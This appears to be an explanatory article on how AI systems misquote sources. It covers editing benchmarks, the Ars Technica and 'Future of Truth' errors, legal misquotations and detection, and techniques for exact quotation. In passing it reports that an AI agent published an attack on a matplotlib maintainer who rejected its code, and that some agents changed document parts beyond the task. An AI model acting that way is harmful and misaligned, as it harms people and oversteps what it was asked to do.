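| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Predicted score after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41 |

For Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, the predictions are

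0.968¹⁰ ≈ 0.72 and 0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56

All five models did better than that, so their losses slowed. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first round trip and 0.6 in the last. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2 points in the first and nothing in the last.

That doesn't necessarily mean the models became more careful. Most of the document sets have fewer than ten edits, so later round trips repeat earlier edits, which can't destroy details they have already destroyed. Averaging over easy and hard documents has a similar effect. If a model never damaged half of its documents and lost 11.4% of what remained of the other half on every round trip, its average would be 94.3 after one round trip, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten it would be about 65, compared with 56 if all the documents degraded at the same rate. The benchmark does mix easy and hard material. Most of the models returned Python code essentially undamaged,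 while fiction and recipes fared worse.

The averages also don't show that most of the damage came in large, sudden drops. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least ten points in one round trip a critical failure. These failures made up 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but 45% of GPT 5.4's runs and 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's had none in all 20 interactions. Finding no errors in the first few edits therefore gives little assurance about the tenth. The weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly corrupted it, which is probably harder to spot because a wrong number, unlike a missing row, doesn't change a table's length.

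Laban and colleagues gave four GPT models basic tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and the final scores fell by about six points on average. GPT 5.4 went from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools' output gave the models more text to read. A program can move a row without retyping it, but the models often used the tools to write out the file again. GPT 5.4 did this for about half of its edits and GPT 5.1 for about four-fifths.

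DELEGATE-52 measures what survives editing, and its scores aren't rates of misquotation. Its scoring ignores some changes that would make a quotation inaccurate, such as "200 g" of butter becoming "0.2 kg" in a recipe. The edits also involve sorting, classifying and converting currencies, which a model can get wrong while copying every word correctly. In Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, the researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps, and point out that commercial products can add checks and specialised tools that their simple setup lacked.

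Agents making ordinary edits to office documents can also damage the surrounding text. *WordInferBench* (2026) tested agents on changes to particular parts of Word documents, and some altered the wording or formatting of parts the task didn't require them to change.

No one seems to have published a retest of DELEGATE-52 on newer models. The newest model in the original test, GPT 5.4, dates from March 2026. GPT 4o, from November 2024, scored only 14.7. Scores have risen so steeply since then that the best models of late 2026 probably score well above 80.9.

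### The Ars Technica retraction

In a newsroom, no error message appears when a quotation doesn't match its source. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected a code contribution from an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent, which then published an attack on him. The article attributed sentences to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written.

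One of the two reporters, Benj Edwards, later explained what had happened in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints in full. By that account, the error took these steps:

1. On Friday 13 February, Edwards was in bed with COVID and a fever, adding material from a new post by Shambaugh to a draft from the day before.
2. He tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code to "extract relevant verbatim source material" for his outline.
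3. The tool refused to process the post, which described harassment, because of a content policy.
4. Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
5. During that exchange he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words, which went into his notes as quotations.
6. He didn't compare the notes with the blog before using them in the draft.
7. His co-author, Kyle Orland, trusted the quotations, and the site published the article that afternoon.

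The false quotations sound plausible. In one, Shambaugh is quoted as warning that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media looked for this quotation in the blog and did not find it (*Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*). Another, which Shambaugh reproduced in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, describes agents that "research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale". Both are smoother and vaguer than most people's blog posts, but a reader would need the original to notice that they are false.

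Shambaugh first guessed that a chatbot had made up quotations because it couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI agents. But by Edwards's account, ChatGPT had the text, so the cause wasn't a failure of access or memory. Without the chat log, outsiders also can't tell whether ChatGPT misquoted anything. Edwards had asked it why another tool refused the post, and an answer to that question would naturally include paraphrase. If ChatGPT didn't put the paraphrase in quotation marks, the mistake was made when the text was copied into the notes, and a model that always quoted accurately wouldn't have prevented it.

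Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (15 February 2026) called the quotations "fabricated" and said that the site's policy forbids publishing AI-generated material unless it is labelled and included for demonstration. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that Edwards lost his job. TheWrap says the article came down on 15 February, but 404 Media says it came down the same Friday. A staff message announcing the removal, which a reader copied into the comments on Shambaugh's blog, supports the Friday date because it mentions that it is Friday afternoon.

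According to Aftermath, Shambaugh's post was only a couple of pages long, so checking each quotation against it would have taken a minute or two.

### The Future of Truth

In May 2026, an imprint of BenBella Books published *The Future of Truth*, Steven Rosenbaum's book about AI and truth. Within a week, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up* reported more than half a dozen false or misattributed quotations in the sections its reporters had reviewed. Rosenbaum had disclosed in the acknowledgements that he used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. In October, he put the number of faulty quotations at 26 in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026).

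The newspaper described five of the faulty quotations in detail, and they went wrong in different ways.

| Person quoted | What was wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Kara Swisher, technology journalist | Swisher "never said that" | Invented |
| Lisa Feldman Barrett, psychologist (two quotations) | Neither is in the book of hers that Rosenbaum cited | Invented |
| Meredith Broussard, professor at New York University | She said the words in a 2023 radio interview, not in the book cited | Misattributed |
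| Lee McIntyre, research fellow at Boston University | The first part is accurate, but he hadn't said the second part in those words | Partly genuine |

Five examples are too few to show how many of the 26 are of each kind. Each kind also needs a different check. Searching the cited book would expose all the errors involving Barrett and Broussard, but the Broussard quotation should be given a new citation rather than deleted, because she really said it. The McIntyre quotation is the hardest to catch because a fact-checker who recognises the first half may not check the rest.

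Rosenbaum writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing. That is plausible, since he used it partly to refine language, and a model asked to polish a chapter may also change the quotations in it. This could explain the extra words in McIntyre's quotation, but not Swisher's quotation, unless the draft already attributed words to her that she hadn't said.

The book went through five rounds of editing with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum says the editing caught the errors that were easy to see, such as dead links and false reference numbers, but missed some that read smoothly. If editors query only what looks wrong, each round removes the clumsy inventions and leaves the fluent ones, so the finished text has fewer errors but the remaining ones are harder to find.

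An invented quotation may fit the speaker's views or contradict them. MediaPost's *Steve Fuller And The Trouble With Truth* (2026) quotes Fuller, who wrote a book on post-truth, as saying that AI's mixing and matching of quotations "might end up producing something that effectively is the truth". McIntyre's reaction gives this view some support. He told The New York Times that the ideas in the quotations it had flagged were "concordant with my work", and that one of the phrases might be acceptable without the quotation marks. Barrett's reaction counts against it. She was quoted as saying that young people integrate "emotional and social signals", which sounded like popular psychology. Barrett, a psychologist, replied that there are no such signals, because the brain gives signals their emotional or social meaning. An author who can't tell whether an invented quotation fits the speaker's views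 without asking the speaker has no good reason to rely on its seeming to fit.

### A real case with false words

Lawyers and litigants have filed false quotations too. In *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive Software*, a federal lawsuit in Colorado, the plaintiff's motion quoted *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision, as giving judges an "inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". The decision exists, but those words aren't in it. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, use the motion as their example of a misquotation, citing the defendant's response from March 2025. They don't name the AI tool that produced the misquotation.

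*Chambers* concerns a court's power to punish bad faith, so even a lawyer who knew the decision might not have suspected the sentence. An invented case is easier to catch because a search for it finds nothing. A search for *Chambers* finds a real decision, so someone has to open it and look for the words.

In a libel suit like Masson's, the altered words might not have mattered if they kept the meaning. Exact wording matters more in a court filing, because lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court's decisions and lawyers argue over how those decisions are worded. A party that substitutes its own wording is in effect changing the law it cites.

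Liu and colleagues count more than 1,000 court filings with citations made up by AI. They also had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents from 92 prompts. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. These rates cover only citations where the case doesn't exist or the name belongs to a different case. They exclude made-up quotations attributed to real cases, like the one in *Harris*, so the true rate of faulty citations is higher.

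### Can models catch the misquotations?

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to test whether AI can also detect such errors. It has 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, early enough that chatbots are unlikely to have written them. The researchers inserted errors into half of the excerpts. They also added 300 statements by language models about what a case had decided. Of the 4,499 citations in the benchmark, 1,107 contain an error, and 167 of those are misquotations.

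A quotation counts as a misquotation if its exact words don't appear in the cited case. To create examples, the researchers had a model replace one or two words of a genuine quotation with near-synonyms, so that a dispute that "falls within those carve-outs" became one that "resides within those exclusions". They kept the meaning the same because they count changes of meaning separately. The original briefs already contained a few differences of style, such as "fact checking" for "factchecking". A system gets credit for flagging one of these but isn't penalized for missing it.

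Six systems then looked for errors in 390 of the entries. They could search the web and look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Five models ran in the researchers' own agent software, and the sixth, Claude Opus 4.8, ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

| System | Misquotations found (%) | All errors found (%) | Flags that were correct (%) |
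|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.2 | 84.4 | 40.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 66.9 | 16.9 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 71.7 | 62.8 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.3 | 65.0 | 28.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 42.9 | 55.1 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0 | 41.1 | 12.0 |

The percentages for the first five models in the researchers' software are consistent with a total of 42 misquotations. If that is the total, GPT-5 missed two. Misquotations were more of a problem for the weaker models, although the paper lists them among the errors that its best agent struggles with. GPT-5 had much more trouble with wrong page numbers, of which it found 52.8%.

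The last column, however, shows that about six in ten of GPT-5's flags were false alarms, compared with about one in four for Claude Code. The false alarms can't be split by type of error because the systems didn't label their flags. In practice the share of false alarms would probably be higher, since half of the excerpts from briefs contained an inserted error and most real briefs presumably contain fewer. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much work a flag creates. A lawyer who can open the opinion will dismiss a false alarm about a quotation in a minute, while a missed misquotation could lead to sanctions. A judge's clerk with hundreds of citations to check may prefer the system that raises fewer flags.

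Some of the false alarms, like the tenant's lost deadline, were caused by a search that found nothing. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't look up. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weaker model, wrongly flagged 66%, apparently because it treats a citation's absence from the database as evidence that the citation was invented. GPT-5 also sometimes found a quotation, searched the same opinion again with slightly different wording, got no result, and became less confident in the original match. In about 8% of the entries, it searched again after finding a match.

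A checker needs the text of an opinion to confirm a quotation from it. A fifth of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. The US federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial databases can cost up to $100 per query. In Canada, where a free database covers all the courts, an Ontario tribunal could reasonably say that checking whether a cited case exists takes "a simple search". Americans who represent themselves often can't do such a search, and they are also the least able to pay a lawyer to do it.

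The agents also found errors that the researchers hadn't inserted. One old brief quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the source has "jurisdiction of all", another had "vesting authority" for "vesting of authority", and a third had "so theoretical and broad" for "so abstract and sweeping". The third could be a stray insertion because it closely resembles the researchers' own synonym swaps, but the other two look like ordinary human slips. Lawyers filed those briefs before ChatGPT existed, so a wrong word in a quotation doesn't prove that a machine wrote it.

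## How can a system make sure that its quotations are exact?

The safest method is to let the model choose a passage and have an ordinary program copy the words. The copied text then matches the stored source in every character, though the model can still choose the wrong passage. Developers can also check quotations after the model has written them, restrict the tokens it may write, or train it to copy better.

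| Approach | What it guarantees | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking and checking | Any quotation that passes an exact match is in the source | A simple search, plus retries or repairs | Correct answers lose their quotations; boundary errors pass |
| Pointing | The words equal the stored source text | Splitting and numbering the source | The model picks the wrong passage, or too little or too much |
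| Constraining | A strict rule allows only unbroken runs of source text; a learned one guarantees nothing | Access to the model's token scores | The copy starts, continues or stops in the wrong place |
| Training | Nothing | Examples, computing time and access to the model's weights | The skill may not carry over to other tasks |

### Asking for a quotation and checking it

The simplest approach is to tell the model to copy word for word, then search the source for each quotation. Instructions were enough for most models in the clinical guideline study, but 31% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations failed even the loosest check. The developer has to decide what the program should do when a quotation fails.

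If a quotation isn't exact, the system can ask the model to try again. If every attempt had an independent 31% chance of failing, only 3% of quotations would fail three times in a row. The real figure would probably be higher, because errors cluster where the correct token is only slightly more likely than the alternatives, and a second attempt meets the same difficulty. A retry is more likely to work if something changes, for instance if the model now sees only the relevant paragraph. Retries can also weaken the evidence, because a model can pass the check by quoting fewer words or an easier sentence, which may not support the claim as well.

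The system has to search the source for the whole quotation, not for one sentence at a time. McCammon asked GPT-5 for the last three sentences of a speech in Congress about police officers who died after the attack on the U.S. Capitol. GPT-5 returned two earlier sentences, about the families' wish for recognition from the people the officers had rescued, then skipped two sentences and added the speaker's last one, "That is not happening, and that is a shame." In the speech, "that" refers to a plaque in the officers' honour, which the speaker had just called for, but in GPT-5's version it refers to the recognition. All three sentences appear in the speech, so only a search for the full quotation finds the error. GPT-5 got this task right more than 90% of the time, so it is tempting to skip the search.

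### Repairing a faulty quotation

A program can find the passage that a faulty quotation most resembles and replace the quotation with the source's own words, instead of asking again. Finding the passage is the hard part, and TimeStampEval tests how well a model does it. The model receives a quotation and a long transcript in which every sentence has a start and end time, and it must return the times of the quoted passage. McCammon's podcast software needs these times to cut the right clip from a recording.

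McCammon's method uses RapidFuzz, a Python library for approximate text matching, to narrow the search before a language model sees anything:

1. The program removes trivial differences from the quotation, such as "Mr. Speaker".
2. It compares the quotation with each sentence of the transcript and keeps the three best matches that score at least 70%.
3. It also looks for the best match anywhere in the joined text, because short fragments match whole sentences poorly.
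4. It adds some surrounding sentences to each match and merges any snippets that overlap.
5. The language model reads these snippets, at most four of them, and returns the start and end times.

The main test used a four-hour session of the House of Representatives with 2,772 sentences. McCammon took 60 passages of one to ten sentences and had Gemini 2.5 Pro alter their punctuation, abbreviations and some of their wording. The altered versions were on average 91% similar to the originals. Each model made three attempts at each passage, and an answer counted only if both timestamps were right.

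| Model | Searching the full transcript (%) | With RapidFuzz first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 84.4 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 72.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.1 | 90.0 |

The average response time fell from 16 seconds to 8, and the average cost of a correct answer fell from 5.5 cents to less than half a cent. The models read about 20 sentences instead of 2,772. Elsewhere the paper reports scores for the full-transcript search that differ from these by up to 5.6 points, but every model still improves. All 60 quotations came from a single transcript, and a model altered them on request, which may make them easier to locate than quotations that drifted unintentionally.

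McCammon advises against using a model for quotations that are already verbatim, because an ordinary search is faster, cheaper and always right. A repair system should therefore try an exact search first, then approximate matching, and call a model only for quotations that are still unmatched.

The system must also be able to report that it found no match, or it will attach an invented quotation to the nearest real passage. McCammon tested this by asking models to find sentences from a different day's session. The three GPT-5 models never reported a match, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave a location in 4 of 18 attempts with ten-sentence passages. The models searched the full transcript, so the test doesn't measure how often they would accept a misleading snippet from RapidFuzz.

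Repairing a quotation can leave the answer around it wrong. Take the tenant's lease from the previous section, where the landlord has 30 days to return the deposit. If a model quotes the clause with "90 days", the program will restore "30 days", but the answer may still tell the tenant to wait 90 days. The program can repair a comma automatically, but if it changes a word or a number, it should send the claim back for checking.

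### Pointing instead of copying

With pointing, software splits the source into numbered sentences, the model answers with a number such as [12] or a range such as [12-14], and a program looks up those sentences and inserts them. Because the model doesn't write the quotation, its language prior can't expand "isn't" or correct a misprint. If the model gives a number that doesn't exist, the program can detect it immediately.

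A pointer is also much shorter than the passage it stands for. If a model makes one independent error per thousand tokens, a five-token pointer is right 99.5% of the time, compared with 82% for a 200-token quotation:

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

But one wrong digit replaces the whole quotation with a different sentence. A reader will notice if the new sentence is about something else, but the mistake could be hard to see in a contract full of similar clauses.

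The arithmetic also covers only slips in writing the number. Choosing the right sentences is much harder, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *LongCite*, found. They tested models on 1,000 questions about long English and Chinese documents. Each model had to answer and cite numbered sentences for its statements. GPT-4o then judged whether the cited sentences supported each statement (recall) and whether each citation was relevant (precision). The citation score combines the two:

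F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The researchers also trained two small models on 44,600 examples of answers with sentence-level citations. LongCite-8B, the better of the two, started from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Citation score | Average length of a citation (tokens) | Answer score without citations | Answer score with citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 72.0 | 85 | 67.6 | 71.7 |
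| Claude 3 Sonnet | 67.2 | 132 | 78.3 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o | 65.6 | 220 | 78.2 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.4 | 174 | 65.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7 | 100 | 60.2 | 52.1 |

Training evidently matters more than size here, since LongCite-8B outscored a model of the same family with nearly nine times as many parameters. GPT-4o's citations averaged about six sentences, so the reader has to find the relevant one. Its answers also got worse when it had to cite as it wrote. A system can instead write the answer first and add the citations afterwards, but this takes longer. The wording of the cited text was not in doubt for any of these models, but they date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models choose sentences.

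### Citation features

Some developers can use an existing feature for pointing instead of building their own. Anthropic's documentation page *Citations* describes a feature that extracts the cited text from the document instead of having Claude write it. Anthropic guarantees that each citation contains a valid pointer to a supplied document. It doesn't charge for the extracted text as output, so long quotations cost less than they would if Claude wrote them.

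The feature divides documents into sentences, and Claude can cite one sentence or several in a row. For plain text, Anthropic returns the character positions where the citation starts and ends. In one of its examples, the citation "The sky is blue." runs from position 20 up to, but not including, position 36. A program can extract those 16 characters from the original file and check that they match the citation. For PDFs, Anthropic returns only a page number or page range, so the program would have to search the page for the quotation.

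Automatic sentence splitting doesn't suit every document. McCammon found that transcription software often ends a sentence after "Mr." or "Inc." A contract may also state a rule in one sentence and its exception in the next. Anthropic lets users supply their own divisions, so a law firm could make each clause a single unit, and a citation would then include both the rule and the exception.

The guarantee doesn't cover the text of the answer, which Claude still generates, including any words it puts in quotation marks. Some statements may also have no citation. When developers use the feature to fill in named fields, Anthropic tells them to check that each field has both a value and a citation, because neither is guaranteed.

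Scanned PDFs without extractable text can't be cited, according to Anthropic. If a PDF has extractable text, the citation will repeat any extraction errors, such as a stray hyphen in the middle of a word.

### Marking the relevant words

A system can also point to a quotation by labelling its tokens instead of giving a number, and the model that does this doesn't need to be able to write. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering system for more than 100,000 research papers on language technology. Its extractor reads a question and a passage, then labels each token as evidence or not. A program copies the stretches labelled as evidence.

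The extractor has 150 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot has. Recski and colleagues trained it on about 21,000 examples labelled by Qwen 3.6 35B, then compared it with four large language models, including Qwen itself. They tested the models on 100 pairs of a query and a passage, after marking the relevant words in each passage by hand. The table shows what share of the extracted words were marked (precision), what share of the marked words each model extracted (recall), and a score that combines the two.

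| Model | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small extractor | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5 | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Mistral Small | 40.4 | 56.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |

The small model did best mainly because it was better at returning nothing when a passage was irrelevant. The researchers considered 53 of the passages irrelevant, and the small model extracted nothing from 60, while one version of Mistral Small extracted nothing from only 35. However, the small model missed more than half of the words the researchers marked, so a reader who wants all the evidence might prefer GLM-5.

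A lead of five points on 100 passages isn't much, especially as the passages came from only 20 queries. The researchers also chose the extractor's cut-off for labelling a token by its score on the same 100 passages, which flatters it a little. (They chose the better of two prompts for some of the large models in the same way.)

Recski and colleagues call the approach "hallucination-free", which is true of the wording, but the selection is still unreliable. Because the extractor labels single tokens, it could also cut a sentence in a way that changes its meaning, which pointers to whole sentences avoid. For example, it could extract only "the drug is safe" from "We found no evidence that the drug is safe". Extending every extract to the ends of its sentence would prevent this but make quotations longer.

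### Forbidding tokens that aren't in the source

In constrained decoding, the model still writes the quotation, but software limits which tokens it can choose. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model GopherCite. GopherCite answered questions with a claim, a document title and a supporting quotation, each between special symbols. After the model wrote the symbol that opens a quotation, the software blocked every token that wouldn't continue an unbroken run of text from the documents. Once the model closed the quotation, it could write freely again.

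The researchers had first tried giving the model a few worked examples, but they struggled to get verbatim quotations that way, especially long ones. After a short round of training, about 75% of its quotations were perfect without the constraint. Because their blocking software was an unfinished prototype, they also penalised wrong quotations in later training, even with the constraint on.

A working constraint of this kind rules out invented words, but it can still produce the wrong quotation. Suppose a contract contains these two sentences:

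*The fee isn't refundable. The fee is payable monthly.*

A user wants the first sentence. After "The fee", the model gives "is" a slightly higher score than "isn". If the contract contained only the first sentence, the constraint would block "is" and the model would continue correctly. But "The fee is" also occurs in the source, so the software allows it. The next word can then only be "payable", and the model quotes the second sentence word for word.

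### How CopyGen works

CopyGen, the method that Zhang, Gao and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to control where a copy continues and stops as well as which words it contains. It leaves the language model unchanged and adds three small networks. The procedure runs as follows while the model writes:

1. The program measures the grounding length, which is the longest run of tokens at the end of the output that also occurs in the source. If it is under five tokens, the model continues as usual.
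2. If the run is long enough, one of the small networks decides whether to start copying.
3. Another predicts how many tokens to copy. The program takes that many from the source, starting where the matching run ends. This is the proposed span. If the run occurs in several places, the program can try a span from each.
4. The language model scores every token in the span, which gives each token a source margin, its lead over the strongest rival.
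5. The last network adds a correction of up to 8 points in either direction.
6. The program accepts tokens until it reaches one whose corrected margin isn't above zero. It writes the accepted prefix, everything before that token, in a single step.

The fifth step is

corrected margin = source margin + learned correction

In the earlier example of the tenant's lease, the model has written "If the tenant gives notice", and the program proposes the rest of the sentence and the start of the next one. The numbers here are hypothetical.

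| Proposed text | Source margin | Learned correction | Corrected margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −0.4 | +1.5 | 1.1 | Accept |
| the landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days. | 6 or more | about 0 | 6 or more | Accept |
| The (start of the next sentence) | 0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 | Stop |

Without the correction, the model would drop the comma and run on into the next sentence. The correction has to raise one thin margin and lower another, which no fixed adjustment can do. When the researchers added one point to every margin, Qwen3-8B's average score on contracts, papers and code rose from 58.0% to 59.5%. The learned correction raised it to 72.9%. The network can tell the cases apart because it also receives the language model's internal state at each token. Its training gives most weight to the tokens that the unaided model is likely to get wrong.

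In the benchmark, the unaided model miscopied "IPv" in a random key as "Ipv" because the margin for the correct token was just below zero. The correction raised the margin above zero, and CopyGen copied the key without a mistake. In the other documented failure, the model stopped one sentence early. There the correction raised the margin above zero for "Control", the first word of the missing sentence.

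CopyGen normally proposes too much text and then trims it. On scientific papers, the median proposal with Qwen3-8B was 197 tokens and the median accepted prefix was 140. Writing whole stretches at once also raised the average speed about fifteenfold across three small models. With Qwen3-8B in two programs that companies use to run models efficiently, the gain was just under sixfold.

### Why simple copying rules did worse

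Zhang, Gao and colleagues compared CopyGen with two simpler rules. One blocks any token that doesn't continue a match with the source, much like GopherCite's constraint. The other finds the longest match and keeps copying from there. The table shows the percentage of perfect answers, averaged over Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral 8B.

| Method | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random keys | Average |
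|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided model | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Blocking rule | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| Longest-match rule | 0.0 | 12.4 | 92.9 | 0.0 | 26.3 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |

The rules lower the average because they can't detect where the requested passage begins and ends. For example, a rule that follows the longest match can continue past the end of a clause. Contracts add another problem because the answer has to be a JSON object, and JSON writes a line break or a quotation mark inside a clause with extra symbols that aren't in the contract. A rule that allows only the contract's exact characters therefore gets line breaks and quotation marks wrong.

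On code, however, both rules beat CopyGen, which can't be seen from the overall averages. A crude rule may be the best choice when the layout makes the boundaries clear. CopyGen's average for code is low mainly because it hardly helped Qwen3-4B, which scored 55.0% with it and 54.2% without.

CopyGen doesn't guarantee exact quotations. About three in ten answers still contained an error, and the contract score stayed very low. It also needs the model's token scores and internal state, so someone who uses a commercial chatbot can't add it. It works best on the kinds of text it was trained on. It raised Ministral 8B's score on scientific papers from 41.4% to 88.3% when its training included papers, but only to 69.0% when it didn't.

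### Training the model to copy

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of a task, produced much larger gains on this benchmark. After fine-tuning alone, the three models averaged 91.3%, and adding CopyGen raised the average to 95.2%. Based on the training times in the paper, Qwen3-8B needed only a little over an hour and a half on one graphics processor to go through all 4,441 examples.

Nearly three-quarters of CopyGen's extra 3.9 points came from one model's improvement on the random keys. Fine-tuned Qwen3-4B copied 56.0% of them perfectly by itself and 90.4% with CopyGen. On contracts, papers and code, CopyGen added only about 0.4 points on average to the fine-tuned models. A developer who has already trained a model for such documents would gain speed from CopyGen but very little accuracy.

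The 91.3% is probably a poor guide to other uses, because the models could learn the benchmark's conventions from training examples of the same four tasks. Nobody tested the fine-tuned models on other kinds of documents or requests. A law firm that always extracts the same clauses in the same format might see similar gains, but a general research assistant might not.

Quote-Tuning makes a model reuse more of Wikipedia's wording, and 2D-RoPE helps a model keep track of its position in regular layouts, but neither guarantees an exact quotation. The model still chooses each token from alternatives, so its quotations need the same check as any other model's.

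### A procedure for exact quotation

A system that depends on exact quotations should use the model to choose passages and ordinary code for everything else. The following procedure combines the methods above:

1. **Fix the source.** Store one version of the text and record which version it is. If it came from a PDF or a scan, compare the important passages with the original pages.
2. **Number it.** Divide the text into units that make sense when quoted alone, such as sentences in an article or whole clauses in a contract.
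3. **Have the model point.** Ask for unit numbers, or use a citation feature that returns them. Reject numbers that don't exist.
4. **Insert the words with a program.** If the user needs only part of a unit, the model can give the first and last few words. The program should accept them only if they identify one place.
5. **Check any quotation the model writes itself.** Search for it exactly first, then with formatting differences removed. If a looser search finds it, display the source's characters instead of the model's. If only an approximate match exists, treat it as a suggestion for a person or a second model to confirm.
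6. **Check the claim.** Someone, or a judge model, should compare the claim with the quotation and the sentences around it, because an exact quotation can still fail to support it.
7. **Keep failures visible.** If no quotation passes, mark the claim as unsupported instead of silently deleting it.
8. **Protect the quotations during editing.** Replace each one with a placeholder such as Q17 while a model revises the text, and put the words back at the end. The model then can't "fix" a quotation while polishing the paragraph around it.

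The system should permit no changes to an access key or a piece of code. Prose may need a few, such as an ellipsis for a cut or square brackets around a changed capital. The developer should list these changes in advance, and the program should log each one it makes. Zhang, Chen and colleagues label matches as exact, normalised or elided, which is a good start, but the log should record the specific change because a later reader can't tell from "normalised" alone whether a dash or a capital letter changed.

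A useful test of the log is whether a program can undo the recorded changes and get back the source text, character for character. Here is a constructed entry for the lease:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Lease, signed version, characters 1,204 to 1,285 |
| Source text | If the tenant gives notice, the landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days. |
| Displayed text | [T]he landlord shall return the deposit within 30 days. |
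| Changes | Removed "If the tenant gives notice, " from the start; changed "t" to "[T]" |
| Wording check | Passed: undoing the changes restores the source |
| Meaning check | Failed: the cut removes a condition |

Every change in this entry follows the usual conventions for quotation, and the wording check passes. The quotation still shouldn't be used, because a tenant who hasn't given notice would read it as a promise to return the deposit within 30 days. A reviewer can see the missing condition in the log without opening the lease, and can fix the quotation by restoring the first five words.
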